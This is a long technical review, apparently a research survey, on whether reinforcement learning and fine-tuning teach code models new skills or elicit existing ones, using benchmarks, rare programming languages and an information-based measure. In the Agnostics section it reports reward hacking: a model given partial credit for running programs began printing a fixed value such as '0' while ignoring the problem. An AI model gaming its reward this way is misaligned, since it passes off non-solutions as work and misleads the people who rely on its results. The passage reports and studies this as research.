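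To compare training methods, Yang trained one small mathematics model four times with reinforcement learning and once with supervised training on 1,405 worked solutions. On 3,000 new problems, all four reinforcement learning models began to solve fewer problems than the starting model at around 200 attempts per problem. At 4,096 attempts they trailed by 10 to 17 problems, which is within the noise, although one run had fallen clearly behind at a lower number of attempts. The supervised model led the starting model throughout, and by 24 problems at 4,096 attempts. This fits what Yue and colleagues found with R1's reasoning, since the worked solutions came from outside the model.

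The evidence on code is thinner. On 542 problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, Yang found no clear crossing for either 1.5B model at 8,000 tokens. At 2,000 tokens, both trained models were below the starting model at every k up to 64, because the limit cut off more of their answers than of the starting model's. *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026) reports a pattern closer to that of Yue and colleagues, with standard reinforcement learning helping on the same two benchmarks with few attempts but only matching or trailing the starting model with many. *LUMOS* (2026) compared versions of OLMo 2 after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, and found no consistent advantage for either on code. The 13B model's HumanEval score rose from 44.8% to 45.3% at pass@1 and fell from 59.0% to 54.4% at pass@8, both within the noise.

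The newest results therefore support Yue and colleagues' main claim that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve. They give less support to the claim that it regularly reduces the range of problems a model can solve. Yang calculates that even 1,000 problems are often too few to detect such a loss, so 279 LiveCodeBench problems can't settle the question for code.

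### Longer training

A few hundred training steps may be too few for a model to find new solutions. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5B model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. They report that the trained model solved some tasks on which the starting model failed at every number of attempts they tested.

However, longer training doesn't prevent losses elsewhere. The released ProRL model is one of the two that fell behind in Yang's test on competition mathematics, and pass@256 kept falling during training in the experiment by Yue and colleagues. These losses and ProRL's gains can both be real, because ProRL's clearest gains came on letter-based puzzles that the starting model was bad at, while that model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics. But ProRL's training set is so broad that it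 is hard to tell what the model learned from which problems.

### From no successes to nearly all

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built DELTA, a set of programming problems, to make this easier to study. One part, Manufactoria, is based on a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The team invented a small text language for describing the factories, with one kind of instruction that removes a colour from the front of the tape and chooses the next step based on it, and another that adds a colour to the end. The prompt explains the language, but neither the language nor the problems existed when the models were pretrained.

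In one family of problems, the program has to accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems, even with 128 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only fully correct programs produced no improvement.

Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of tests a program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. When they instead used partial credit only as a warm-up and then switched to the strict reward, under 1% of programs were fully correct for about 450 steps. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and the trained model eventually solved the whole family.

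This is strong evidence against a fixed limit on what reinforcement learning can teach. Zero successes in 12,800 attempts doesn't prove that the model had no chance of succeeding, but it makes an average success rate above about one in 4,000 unlikely. Training also generated 768 programs per step, so it could find solutions too rare to appear in the test. Li and Liu propose judging such cases by a model's "accessible support", meaning what it can produce in practice within a limited budget. By that standard, training created a capability in DELTA, even though the model presumably drew on what it already knew about branching and loops.

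The method failed on a harder family of Manufactoria problems, where the model never wrote a fully correct program even when training gave partial credit. Practice on other problems helped only if they were closely related. Training on pattern matching prepared the model for the sequence problems, but equally difficult training on reading the colours as binary numbers did not.

### Combining skills the model already has

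Solving a new problem may require only a new combination of old skills, which falls somewhere between elicitation and teaching. DELTA also contains problems in which the model must write a simulation of bouncing balls. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on six separate skills, including moving containers, gravity and multiple balls. The model then solved 60 to 70% of problems that combined two of these skills in ways it had not practised, up from almost none. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising a starting position that makes the motion repeat exactly.

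In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) found much less transfer. Models that had mastered two skills separately almost always failed when a problem required both. Sun and colleagues suggest that coding skills are easier to combine because a programmer can often join two working modules without inventing a new method.

Transfer is more reliable when training includes combined tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. Compared with reinforcement learning on single problems, this raised accuracy on the chains from 40.3% to 69.4% in a 4B model and from 58.5% to 78.4% in a 30B model. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also helped with the separate skills, but training on the separate skills didn't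 reliably help with the combined tasks. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a number game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The models reused partial solutions in arrangements absent from training, but still did poorly on some of the more lopsided ones.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning alone can start this process. Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that it can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could extend chains of two steps to chains of three to five, but only if earlier supervised fine-tuning had included two-step chains. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had all the separate skills.

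The model's initial success rate may explain much of the disagreement. A model that gets each step right 40% of the time completes a four-step chain in 2.6% of attempts, so most groups of attempts contain no correct answer to reward. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), plain reinforcement learning on chains of four text operations never reached 3% accuracy. After supervised training on combined examples, the models scored about 40% and 48% on two versions of the task, and reinforcement learning then raised them to about 50% and 61%.

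### When random rewards work

If reinforcement learning often strengthens abilities a model already has, even a poor reward might sometimes be enough to improve its results. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. The model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers earned the reward.

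Random rewards contain no information about mathematics. This model often works through a problem by writing Python, without running it, and its answers are more accurate when it does. During training with random rewards, the share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%. Training seems to have amplified a method the model already used. The same rewards mostly failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which lacked this useful behaviour.

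*Reasoning or Memorization?*, by another group later in 2025, disputed this explanation. It found that Qwen2.5 could complete many MATH-500 problems after seeing only part of the question, which suggests that the test had leaked into its pretraining data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards improved the model. Random rewards may therefore have helped the model recall answers as well as write more code, and in either case the gain came from something already in the model.

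The result concerns math problems that a model answers through code. It doesn't show that random rewards make a model better at programming, where a benchmark runs the program and checks its output.

### Learning from tests in any language

*Agnostics* applies reinforcement learning with real tests to languages that have little training data. It states every problem in terms of what a program reads and prints, so it doesn't need a small compiler for each language to translate the tests, as MultiPL-T did. A language model rewrites existing exercises into this form where necessary. For each new language, a person supplies a short configuration file with the commands to install the language and run a program. The software then rewards a program only if every output is correct.

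The team trained a separate copy of Qwen3 for each language on 5,369 competition problems, with 32 attempts per problem. The table shows pass@1 (%) on 499 LiveCodeBench problems in the same input-and-output form, before and after training.

| Model | Lua | Julia | R | OCaml | Fortran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 11 → 23 | 10 → 22 | 10 → 15 | 1 → 7 | 0 → 15 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11 → 25 | 9 → 25 | 9 → 19 | 0 → 7 | 0 → 17 |

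All the gains are larger than chance would explain. On MultiPL-E, where the model writes a function instead of a whole program, the 4B model gained only 3 points each in Lua and Julia, and 7 in R. Part of the larger gains in the table may therefore come from learning how to read input and print output in each language.

The Fortran results show how little ability a model may need at the start. When the researchers gave the original 4B model as many attempts at the training problems as the trained model had made, it wrote 158 correct programs, a success rate of 0.09%. During training, the rate averaged 6.64%, so rewarding rare successes was enough to make them much more common. Because the model started with such low scores in Fortran and OCaml, the team also added advice from OpenAI's o3 to the training prompts, such as a reminder that Fortran arrays normally start at 1. They left this advice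 out of the test, so the model must have learned some of it from the prompts or learned the same rules from the rewards.

An automated review found syntax errors in 55% of the 4B model's OCaml programs before training and 35% afterwards. Misuse of built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%, while faulty logic rose from 18% to 25%. More basic errors probably hid some of those logical faults before training, as with the Julia programs of Samaraweera and colleagues.

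Partial credit did harm here, although DELTA's model needed it. When the team gave a fifth of the full reward to programs that ran but printed the wrong answer, the model began writing ones that ignored the problem and printed a fixed value such as "0". Sun and colleagues gave DELTA's model partial credit for passing some of the tests, which is harder to exploit, and removed it after the warm-up.

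Imitating a stronger model also worked less well than the results of Yue and colleagues might suggest. Fine-tuning the 4B model on Fortran solutions by Claude Sonnet 4 raised its score to only 3%. But Sonnet was also weak at Fortran, scoring 12%, so many of its solutions were probably wrong, and the training set covered fewer than 2,000 problems.

The paper says that training in one language doesn't lower performance in others, but its own scores for Qwen3 4B disagree.

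| Trained on | Python | Lua | Julia | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 34.3 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Lua | 33.0 | 23.0 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| Julia | 35.1 | 8.4 | 22.0 | 3.9 |
| R | 31.6 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 15.0 |

Python scores hardly changed, but R scores fell by more than half after training on Lua or Julia. Those two drops are about four standard errors each, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The 8B model's scores in each of the three smaller languages also fell when it trained on another, though by no more than 4 points. For the three models from other families, 15 of the 18 comparable scores rose, mostly by less than a point.

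Reinforcement learning preserved older abilities well in *RL's Razor*, so the drop in R is surprising. It may come from how the model reads input rather than from forgetting R itself. R has several ways to read input and only one works everywhere, which is why the team specified it in the R training prompt. A model trained to read input in Lua or Julia may use the wrong one in R, and then even a correct algorithm would fail every test.

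## Gleam and MoonBit: languages the model had hardly seen

Reinforcement learning could improve Qwen3's Fortran because the model already wrote correct programs sometimes. Gleam and MoonBit, by contrast, are so new that most models had little chance to learn them in pretraining. A model that writes good Gleam today must therefore have learned much of the syntax and most of the library function names after pretraining.

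Gleam is a functional language for concurrent programs, and its first stable version came out in March 2024. MoonBit is a general-purpose language for cloud computing, and its compiler became available in December 2024. In July 2025 GitHub had about 2,900 Gleam repositories and 400 MoonBit ones, compared with 22,200 for Racket and 21.5 million for Python. Qwen2.5-Coder's training data was collected only up to March 2024, when there were 560 Gleam repositories and 7 MoonBit ones. Outsiders can't check how many of those the model trained on.

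Many studies of rare languages use languages designed for a single field, such as chip design. *CangjieBench* (2026) points out that a model may score low in such a language because it lacks knowledge of the field as well as of the language. Gleam and MoonBit largely avoid this problem because their tests are ordinary programming exercises.

### The same problems in nine languages

After their study of R and Racket, Giagnorio and colleagues wrote *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, for which they translated three benchmarks into Gleam and MoonBit: HumanEval, MBPP, and a set of 227 harder problems from the multilingual benchmark McEval. They also translated the McEval set into seven better-known languages. ChatGPT drafted the translations and the researchers corrected them by hand. The tests needed major fixes because ChatGPT's knowledge of both languages was so limited. Gleam's creator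 reviewed 50 of the translated problems and mostly suggested stylistic changes.

On the hard set, GPT-4o, o3-mini and two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models scored 59 to 89% in Python and Java, 27 to 84% in five low-resource languages, and 0.2 to 1.1% in Gleam and MoonBit.

Scores on the easier benchmarks reached 20%, but some of those problems require almost no knowledge of the language. In one, the model has to complete a MoonBit function that computes the volume of a cube. The prompt supplies the function's first line, so the model only has to write "return l * l * l", which would also work in Java.

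Most failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors. They made up about two thirds of GPT-4o's failures and as many as 90% of o3-mini's. In the better-known languages, the share was typically below 10%, except in Java, where it was about 30%.

### Examples, documentation and training

The team tried several remedies. The table shows the percentage pass@1 for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on the hard problems. The last row uses the base model, and all the others use the instruction-tuned model.

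| Remedy | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Five similar functions in the prompt | 1.32 | 5.81 |
| Retrieved documentation in the prompt | 0.88 | 7.05 |
| A short manual in the prompt | 1.76 | 6.61 |
| Fine-tuning on documented functions | 3.04 | 10.93 |
| Continued pretraining of the base model | 12.47 | 25.86 |

For the retrieved documentation, a smaller model planned a solution, wrote a search query for each step and summarised the results. The team built the manual around the benchmark problems and included every construct those problems required, so it was a more generous test. Putting the manual in the prompt raised the Gleam HumanEval score from 6.5% to 15.6% but hardly helped with the hard problems, so having the rules available was not enough for this model to write longer programs.

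Both kinds of training used LoRA at rank 16 and five passes over the data. For fine-tuning, the team extracted functions with written descriptions, 13,534 in Gleam and 2,444 in MoonBit. Continued pretraining used whole files and the official documentation. The team applied it to the base model because earlier work had found that continued pretraining damages an instruction-tuned model's ability to follow requests.

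Continued pretraining also used more data than fine-tuning, with 28.3 million tokens against 3.6 million in Gleam and 13.7 million against 0.5 million in MoonBit. The team attributes the advantage of continued pretraining to this difference, which arises because most functions have no description and fine-tuning on documented functions has to leave them out. A fair comparison would require training the same starting model on the same functions in both ways. The results show that training on whole files lets a trainer use more of the little code that exists, but not that a model learns more from each token this way.

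The models scored higher in MoonBit than in Gleam with half as many tokens, so the amount of data can't fully explain the scores. MoonBit's function definitions look much like Rust's, and its designers set out to make the language easy for AI models to use.

### Adding the difference between two models

Continued pretraining produced a base model that knew some Gleam but had no training in following instructions. Instead of putting it through instruction tuning, the team took the numbers in the released instruction-tuned model, subtracted those in the released base model, and added the result to its own:

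W_new = W_language + (W_instruct − W_base)

Each W is the full set of a model's weights, and W_language is the weights of the base model after training on Gleam or MoonBit. The step requires three models of the same size and design. It involves no further training and can run on an ordinary processor.

Rearranging the formula gives W_instruct + (W_language − W_base). The term in parentheses is the change in weights from training on the Gleam files, which with LoRA is the small correction γBA. The method therefore amounts to training a correction on the base model and adding it to the instruction-tuned one. It assumes that this correction and the changes from instruction tuning interfere little with each other.

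*GIFT* (2026) traces the idea to two papers from 2024, *RE-Adapt* and *Chat Vector*. A third paper from that year, *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, applied it to Llama 3 after further pretraining. The combined model scored 4 to 5 points higher on average than the standard instruction-tuned version.

The gains in Gleam were much larger. Each cell gives pass@1 before and after adding the difference.

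| Model | Language | HumanEval | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Gleam | 32.99 → 56.23 | 12.47 → 26.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | MoonBit | 41.62 → 50.71 | 25.86 → 32.60 |
| Qwen3 8B | Gleam | 18.57 → 51.88 | 4.36 → 22.33 |
| Qwen3 8B | MoonBit | 36.82 → 44.42 | 19.87 → 19.82 |

The 32B model's gain on hard Gleam problems is more than three standard errors by the cautious measure used for StarCoder, and its gain on hard MoonBit problems is about one and a half. It scores 32.6% on the hard MoonBit problems, about the same as the released instruction-tuned version scores on the same problems in Racket (33.0%) and Haskell (31.6%).

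The difference the team added can contain hardly any knowledge of Gleam, because the instruction-tuned model it came from scores 0.4% on the hard problems. The language-trained base model scores 12.5%, and the combination scores 26.1%. More than half of the final score therefore depends on skills the model's developers had trained for other purposes. In the Qwen3 model, these include reasoning at length before answering.

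The training included no replay of other languages, and the paper reports the trained models' scores only in Gleam and MoonBit. Nobody measured Python or Java afterwards, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether the training caused forgetting of other languages.

### Syntax learned, problem-solving reused

The change in error types roughly indicates what each step contributed. The team generated ten programs for each of 736 problems in each language. If the error counts cover all three benchmarks, the scores and error counts give the following percentages of all programs before and after adding the weight difference.

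| Model | Language | Correct | Syntax error | Valid syntax, but fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | Gleam | 33.6 → 45.8 | 10.2 → 7.8 | 56.2 → 46.5 |
| 32B | MoonBit | 38.3 → 46.3 | 8.8 → 2.3 | 53.0 → 51.4 |
| 8B | Gleam | 16.6 → 42.1 | 6.3 → 7.1 | 77.1 → 50.8 |
| 8B | MoonBit | 34.1 → 37.2 | 7.4 → 25.3 | 58.5 → 37.4 |

The Qwen models learned most of the syntax from continued pretraining. Without training, even GPT-4o made syntax errors in well over half of its Gleam programs, while the Qwen models made them in a tenth or less after continued pretraining. Adding the weight difference then mostly fixed Gleam programs that had valid syntax but failed, as one would expect if it made the models better at solving problems and following the request.

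The MoonBit results are less consistent. Most of the 32B model's gain came from fewer syntax errors, even though the added difference must have contained almost no knowledge of MoonBit. The base model may have kept writing past the end of its function or mixed prose into the code, and instruction tuning corrects both. In the 8B model, syntax errors more than tripled. The team suggests that a small model has too little capacity for both skills, but the added difference may also have shifted the model back towards the syntax of languages it knew better.

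These categories don't separate library knowledge from reasoning. A program that calls a function missing from Gleam's library can have valid syntax, so it counts in the last column along with programs that use a wrong algorithm.

Python scores help separate the two. The released instruction-tuned 32B model solves 70.6% of the hard problems in Python, while the Gleam-trained version solves 26.1% of them in Gleam. So at least three fifths of the remaining Gleam failures must be on problems that the released model can solve in Python. Most of what the Gleam-trained version still lacks is probably skill in Gleam itself, including the habit of working without loops, which Gleam doesn't have.

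### Ballerina: easy problems first, then harder ones

Samaraweera and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on fewer than 1,000 programs in Ballerina, a language for cloud services. The model then scored 56.0% on MultiPL-E, which shows that a small amount of data can be enough for the basics. On LiveCodeBench competition problems, the same fine-tuning raised the score only from 2.9% to 9.9%.

The team then used reinforcement learning on about 500 competition problems, chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. The LiveCodeBench score rose to 25.0%. *Agnostics* reports 34.3% for the smaller Qwen3 4B in Python on problems of the same kind. The MultiPL-E score fell from 56.0% to 49.7%, a difference of about ten problems out of 159, which could be chance.

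The fine-tuning probably taught the model enough Ballerina for simple functions, and the reinforcement learning made it better at using the language on problems that take more thought. Samaraweera and colleagues argue that fine-tuning has to come first in a new language, because a model that rarely produces a valid program gets almost no reward. The argument is plausible, but they did not try reinforcement learning alone in Ballerina. They also report no scores in other languages after training.

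### Q: easier to read than to write

Q is a terse language that banks use to analyse market data. Most large models have had some Q in their training data, so it is a less extreme case than Gleam. A team from Morgan Stanley and the AI company Prime Intellect translated 678 LeetCode exercises into Q, kept 136 for testing, and trained Qwen2.5 models on the rest (*Technical Report*, 2025).

Before training, the 32B model wrote a correct Q program from a description for 6.6% of the test problems. It succeeded 0.7% of the time when translating a working Python solution into Q, and 84.6% of the time when translating from Q to Python. The model could evidently solve such problems, but even a finished Python solution didn't help it write the Q program.

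The 84.6% figure overstates how well the model reads Q. LeetCode exercises are well known, and the Q versions keep names that hint at the exercise, such as "citations", so the model could sometimes recognise the exercise and write the Python from memory.

The team trained the models in three stages. Continued pretraining on 1.6 million tokens of Q code and documentation brought small gains. Fine-tuning on the translated exercises and then reinforcement learning raised the 32B model's pass@1 score to 59%, about twice that of Claude Opus 4, the best commercial model in the comparison.

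Continued pretraining helped the later stages in Gleam, but not in MoonBit. The 7B model solved 46.3% of the MoonBit problems when the team fine-tuned it directly, and 37.5% when continued pretraining came first. The difference is only 12 problems, so it is weak evidence of harm, but it shows no benefit. The Gleam collection was almost 18 times as large as the MoonBit one.

According to the team, the model was "acquiring a mapping from Python to Q" rather than learning Q from first principles. By this account, it reused its existing problem-solving ability and learned a new syntax. This is a drawback for users because real Q code mostly consists of short database queries, while the training exercises look like Python. The team's impression was that the models often answered questions about ordinary Q better before fine-tuning than after.

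Better prompting helped the stronger models most. Opus 4 solved 39.7% of the problems when given four attempts. That rose to 54.4% when it received feedback after each failure, and to 66.9% when the prompt also included a short language reference and sample programs. The untrained 32B Qwen went from 6.6% to 11.8%, and GPT-4.1 stayed at 2.9%.

### Learning a language while solving the problem

Strong models with the right tools can close much of the gap without training. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, tested this on Cangjie, a general-purpose language that Huawei released in 2024. They translated 155 HumanEval problems and gave models increasing access to the official documentation. In the last condition, models could also run code and check their solutions against some of the tests, and the remaining tests determined the final score. The table shows the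 percentage of problems solved.

| Model | No help | One search | Repeated searches | Documentation and running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.23 | 40.00 | 47.10 | 63.23 |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.74 | 46.45 | 52.90 | 73.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.16 | 59.35 | 65.81 | 81.94 |

A 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder that the team trained on Cangjie scored 34.84%. Shen and colleagues conclude that learning during the task works better than fine-tuning, but the model they trained was far smaller than the others. Running code mattered a good deal, since without it Qwen3-Max scored 53.55%, about the same as with repeated searches.

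Before it had read any documentation, DeepSeek-V3.2 repaired 56% of 32 faulty Cangjie programs, but it could not translate any Java programs into the language. A faulty program already shows the syntax, so the model only had to fix the bug.

The most extreme tests use esoteric languages, which people invent as puzzles or jokes. Brainfuck has eight single-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models 80 problems in each of five such languages, with the language's documentation in the prompt. The best models solved all 80 in Python. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even with five rounds of feedback from running the code. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by 0.8 points on average.

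GPT-5.4 made different kinds of errors in different languages. In the three rarest languages, 70 to 100% of its programs failed before they could run. In Brainfuck and in Befunge-98, where the program moves around a two-dimensional grid, it usually wrote valid code that did the wrong thing.

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) showed that these results were not a firm limit by letting models work as agents. The agents could keep files, run unlimited experiments, and submit up to three solutions per problem. On the same problems in four of the languages, GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%. GPT-5.4 went from 0% to 100% in Whitespace without any change to its weights.

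In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, both agents often wrote Python programs that generated the code instead of writing it directly, so that Python could keep track of the memory cells. On one Brainfuck problem, Opus first wrote a 1,884-character program directly, which failed, then generated a 24,500-character program that passed. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited such generators, the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus. Generators written in JavaScript worked nearly as well as those in Python.

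This is strong evidence that an agent can reuse its programming ability in a language it hardly knows. Brainfuck is unusual, though, because its rules fit on one page and it has no library to learn. Gleam's rules and library take far more space to describe, and the Qwen models in that study could not test their programs before answering.

Weaker agents did much worse, and a written description of the generator strategy helped them little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems on its own and 12 with the description. With a small library of working Python helper code, which contained no solutions to the test problems, it solved 64. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the description and to 53 with the library. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three, solved only 7 with the library.

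## How to tell elicitation from teaching: counting what training adds

Qwen2.5-Coder had to learn Gleam's syntax from new files, but it already had most of the programming skill it applied to Gleam. It is usually harder to separate what a model learns in fine-tuning from what it could already do, and researchers disagree about how much fine-tuning teaches. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues at Meta fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen requests and answers, and it became a capable assistant. Their paper, *LIMA*, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

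Raghavendra and colleagues responded in 2024 by testing Llama and Mistral models on tasks that included mathematics and coding. Scores kept rising as the number of training examples grew. A handful of examples was enough to fix the answers' style, but not the reasoning. The two groups partly measured different things, because *LIMA* had people and GPT-4 choose the better of two answers, and good style helps an answer win such comparisons.

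Neither accuracy nor the number of examples is enough to tell elicitation from teaching. Accuracy may keep rising because the model is still learning something new, or because later examples make a rare success more reliable. Teaching can also take fewer examples than elicitation. Samaraweera and colleagues taught Qwen3-8B basic Ballerina, which it hardly knew, with fewer than 1,000 programs. Cassano and colleagues used about 40,000 to improve StarCoderBase's Racket, although it could already write many such programs when given 50 tries. The number of examples can also grow without adding facts. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a dissertation by Zitong Yang (2026), a model expands a small collection of documents into a larger and more varied one, because learning from small collections after pretraining is so inefficient.

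### Counting in bits

Donoway and colleagues measure how much information a model takes from its training data. Their measure, excess description length, uses the link between prediction and compression. If a model assigns probability p to an answer, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to record it. An answer with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 0.71 takes about half a bit. This number of bits is the ordinary training loss, with logarithms in base 2.

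Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of requests, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the first answer, encoded using the model's predictions. Both then train their copies on it in the same way, and she uses the updated model to encode the second answer, and so on through the list. Answers that the model predicts well take few bits. By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, so the bits she sent were enough to convey everything the training answers contributed to it.

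Some of those bits describe details of individual answers that no amount of training would make predictable. To remove them, Donoway and colleagues subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and n is the number of examples. L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same kind. The sum includes only the first pass through the data, even if training makes several.

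Suppose two training runs use 100 examples each, and in both the loss falls from 3 bits per example to 0.5. In the first run, the loss is 3 bits on each of the first five examples and 0.5 on each of the other 95, for a total of 62.5 bits. The finished model's loss on 100 new examples would total 50 bits, so training added 12.5 bits of information. In the second run, the loss falls evenly over all 100 examples and totals about 175 bits, so training added about 125 bits, ten times as much. We would expect a fast drop like the first run's if training only had to select among abilities the model already had.

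Training can change a model's behaviour a lot by adding only a few bits of information. If a model has eight equally likely ways to respond to a kind of request, and each gives a different answer, one example adds 3 bits of information by ruling out seven of them. That could improve thousands of later answers.

Random labels provide a check on the method. If a coin toss decides whether each answer is "yes" or "no", every training answer takes about 1 bit to encode when the model first sees it. The model can memorise these answers on later passes, but answers from new coin tosses still take 1 bit each. With 100 examples, the method therefore measures 100 − 100 = 0 bits of learning, however much the model trains on the random labels.

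The result can also be negative. If memorising the coin tosses made the model overconfident, its loss on new ones might average 1.5 bits each, and the measure would be 100 − 150 = −50. Donoway and colleagues take a negative average as a sign that training has made the model worse at predicting the kind of data it was trained on. But the measure compares the trained model with its average during the first pass, so a model that overfits late in training can have a negative value and still be better than when it started. Small negative values may be noise. If the loss on single examples typically varies by 1 bit, the sum over 100 examples varies by about 10, almost as much as the 12.5 bits in the first run above.

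### Repeating the count with more data

A single total is hard to interpret, so Donoway and colleagues look at how the number of bits absorbed per example changes as the training set grows. In elicitation this number should fall from the start, because the first few examples supply nearly all the bits, while in teaching it should rise before it falls.

They explain the rise with a simple model of a task that has many separate parts. Suppose each program in a new language uses one of 100 equally common library functions. A program takes 3 more bits to encode if the code model hasn't seen its function before, and one example is enough to learn a function. The table compares this with a run that absorbs 12.5 bits from its first five examples and none from later ones.

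| Training examples | Elicitation, total bits | Per example | Teaching, total bits | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 0.25 | 27 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 12.5 | 0.06 | 178 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.30 |

After ten examples, training has added less to the model that needs teaching than to the other model. The examples cover at most ten of the 100 functions, which helps with few new programs. A small total is therefore a sign of elicitation only if the model has also improved a lot.

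Learning the answer format can make teaching look like elicitation early in training. If every example in a set of exercises contains a bare function with no explanation, the model quickly learns this format, and the loss on all later examples drops. Bits per example therefore fall at first, even if the model still has to learn the skill itself, and rise only when it begins to learn that skill. Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring the loss only on the part of the output that contains the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

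That separation is difficult for code because every part of the answer involves syntax. A trainer could first fine-tune the model on Python exercises with the same layout, then count the bits it absorbs from OCaml exercises. That count would still include OCaml's syntax, which is part of what the model has to learn, but it would exclude the habit of stopping after one function, which the model would already have learned from the Python exercises.

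A larger problem is that the measure scores how well a model predicts code, not whether the programs it writes work. *HPC-Coder*'s perplexity kept improving after its programs had begun to get worse, so a count of bits would have shown learning while the model was losing the skill its developers wanted. The measure would also count what a model learned about naming and layout from a company's files, or about writing insecure code from insecure examples. Because the test examples come from the same source as the training data, the measure can't detect forgetting in other programming languages.

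The bit count also depends on the training settings. If a low learning rate stretched the fast drop in the first run from five examples to 50, the total would rise from 12.5 bits to 125, and elicitation would look like teaching. Donoway and colleagues therefore advise keeping the training method fixed when comparing tasks or models. Their analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't yet apply to reinforcement learning on Fortran or on DELTA's robot factories.

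### Experiments with few bits and few parameters

Donoway and colleagues summarise experiments on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. On arithmetic and reasoning tasks, bits per token fell steadily with more data when the model already had the ability, and rose at first when it didn't. Shuffling the labels brought the measure close to zero.

In one of these experiments, researchers first taught a model multiplication in ordinary operator notation, then measured how much information it needed for a task that relied on multiplication. It needed roughly 10 to 100 times less than without this preparation, and the curve changed from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern. Changing what the model knew beforehand gives stronger evidence than comparing different tasks, which could differ in many other ways.

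*Bits That Count* reports similar results for reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large part of the model's best performance, while teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. The tasks it names do not include writing programs.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the number of trainable parameters rather than the data, and trains only a randomly chosen subset. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

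At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 3,200 bits, or 400 characters of text. A new skill would hardly fit in that, so the first half of the gain must depend almost entirely on what the model already had. The 95% figure is less conclusive because 10,000 parameters could hold up to 40,000 characters, enough for a short language manual. Trained parameters rarely store anything close to their limit, but the parameter count alone doesn't rule out some teaching in the second half of the gain.

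The counts of bits and parameters can also be combined. In the experiments that Donoway and colleagues summarise, fine-tuning with a small adapter such as LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning once the adapter had to store too much. That happened at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation, and at more than 1 for teaching. They leave open why the thresholds have these values. If someone measured the thresholds on code and they held, a trainer could shrink the adapter until scores dropped and see which range the bits per parameter fell into.

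### Facts the model half knew

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) showed in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* that one training run can involve both elicitation and teaching. They used the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of symptoms and other features of disease that gives each term an arbitrary identifier, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 pairs of terms and identifiers. Before training, the model gave the correct identifier for 2.8% of the terms, and it learned 71.9% in 20 passes over the data.

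Before training, they asked the model for each identifier 50 times at a temperature of 1. If at least one answer was right, they counted the fact as latent.

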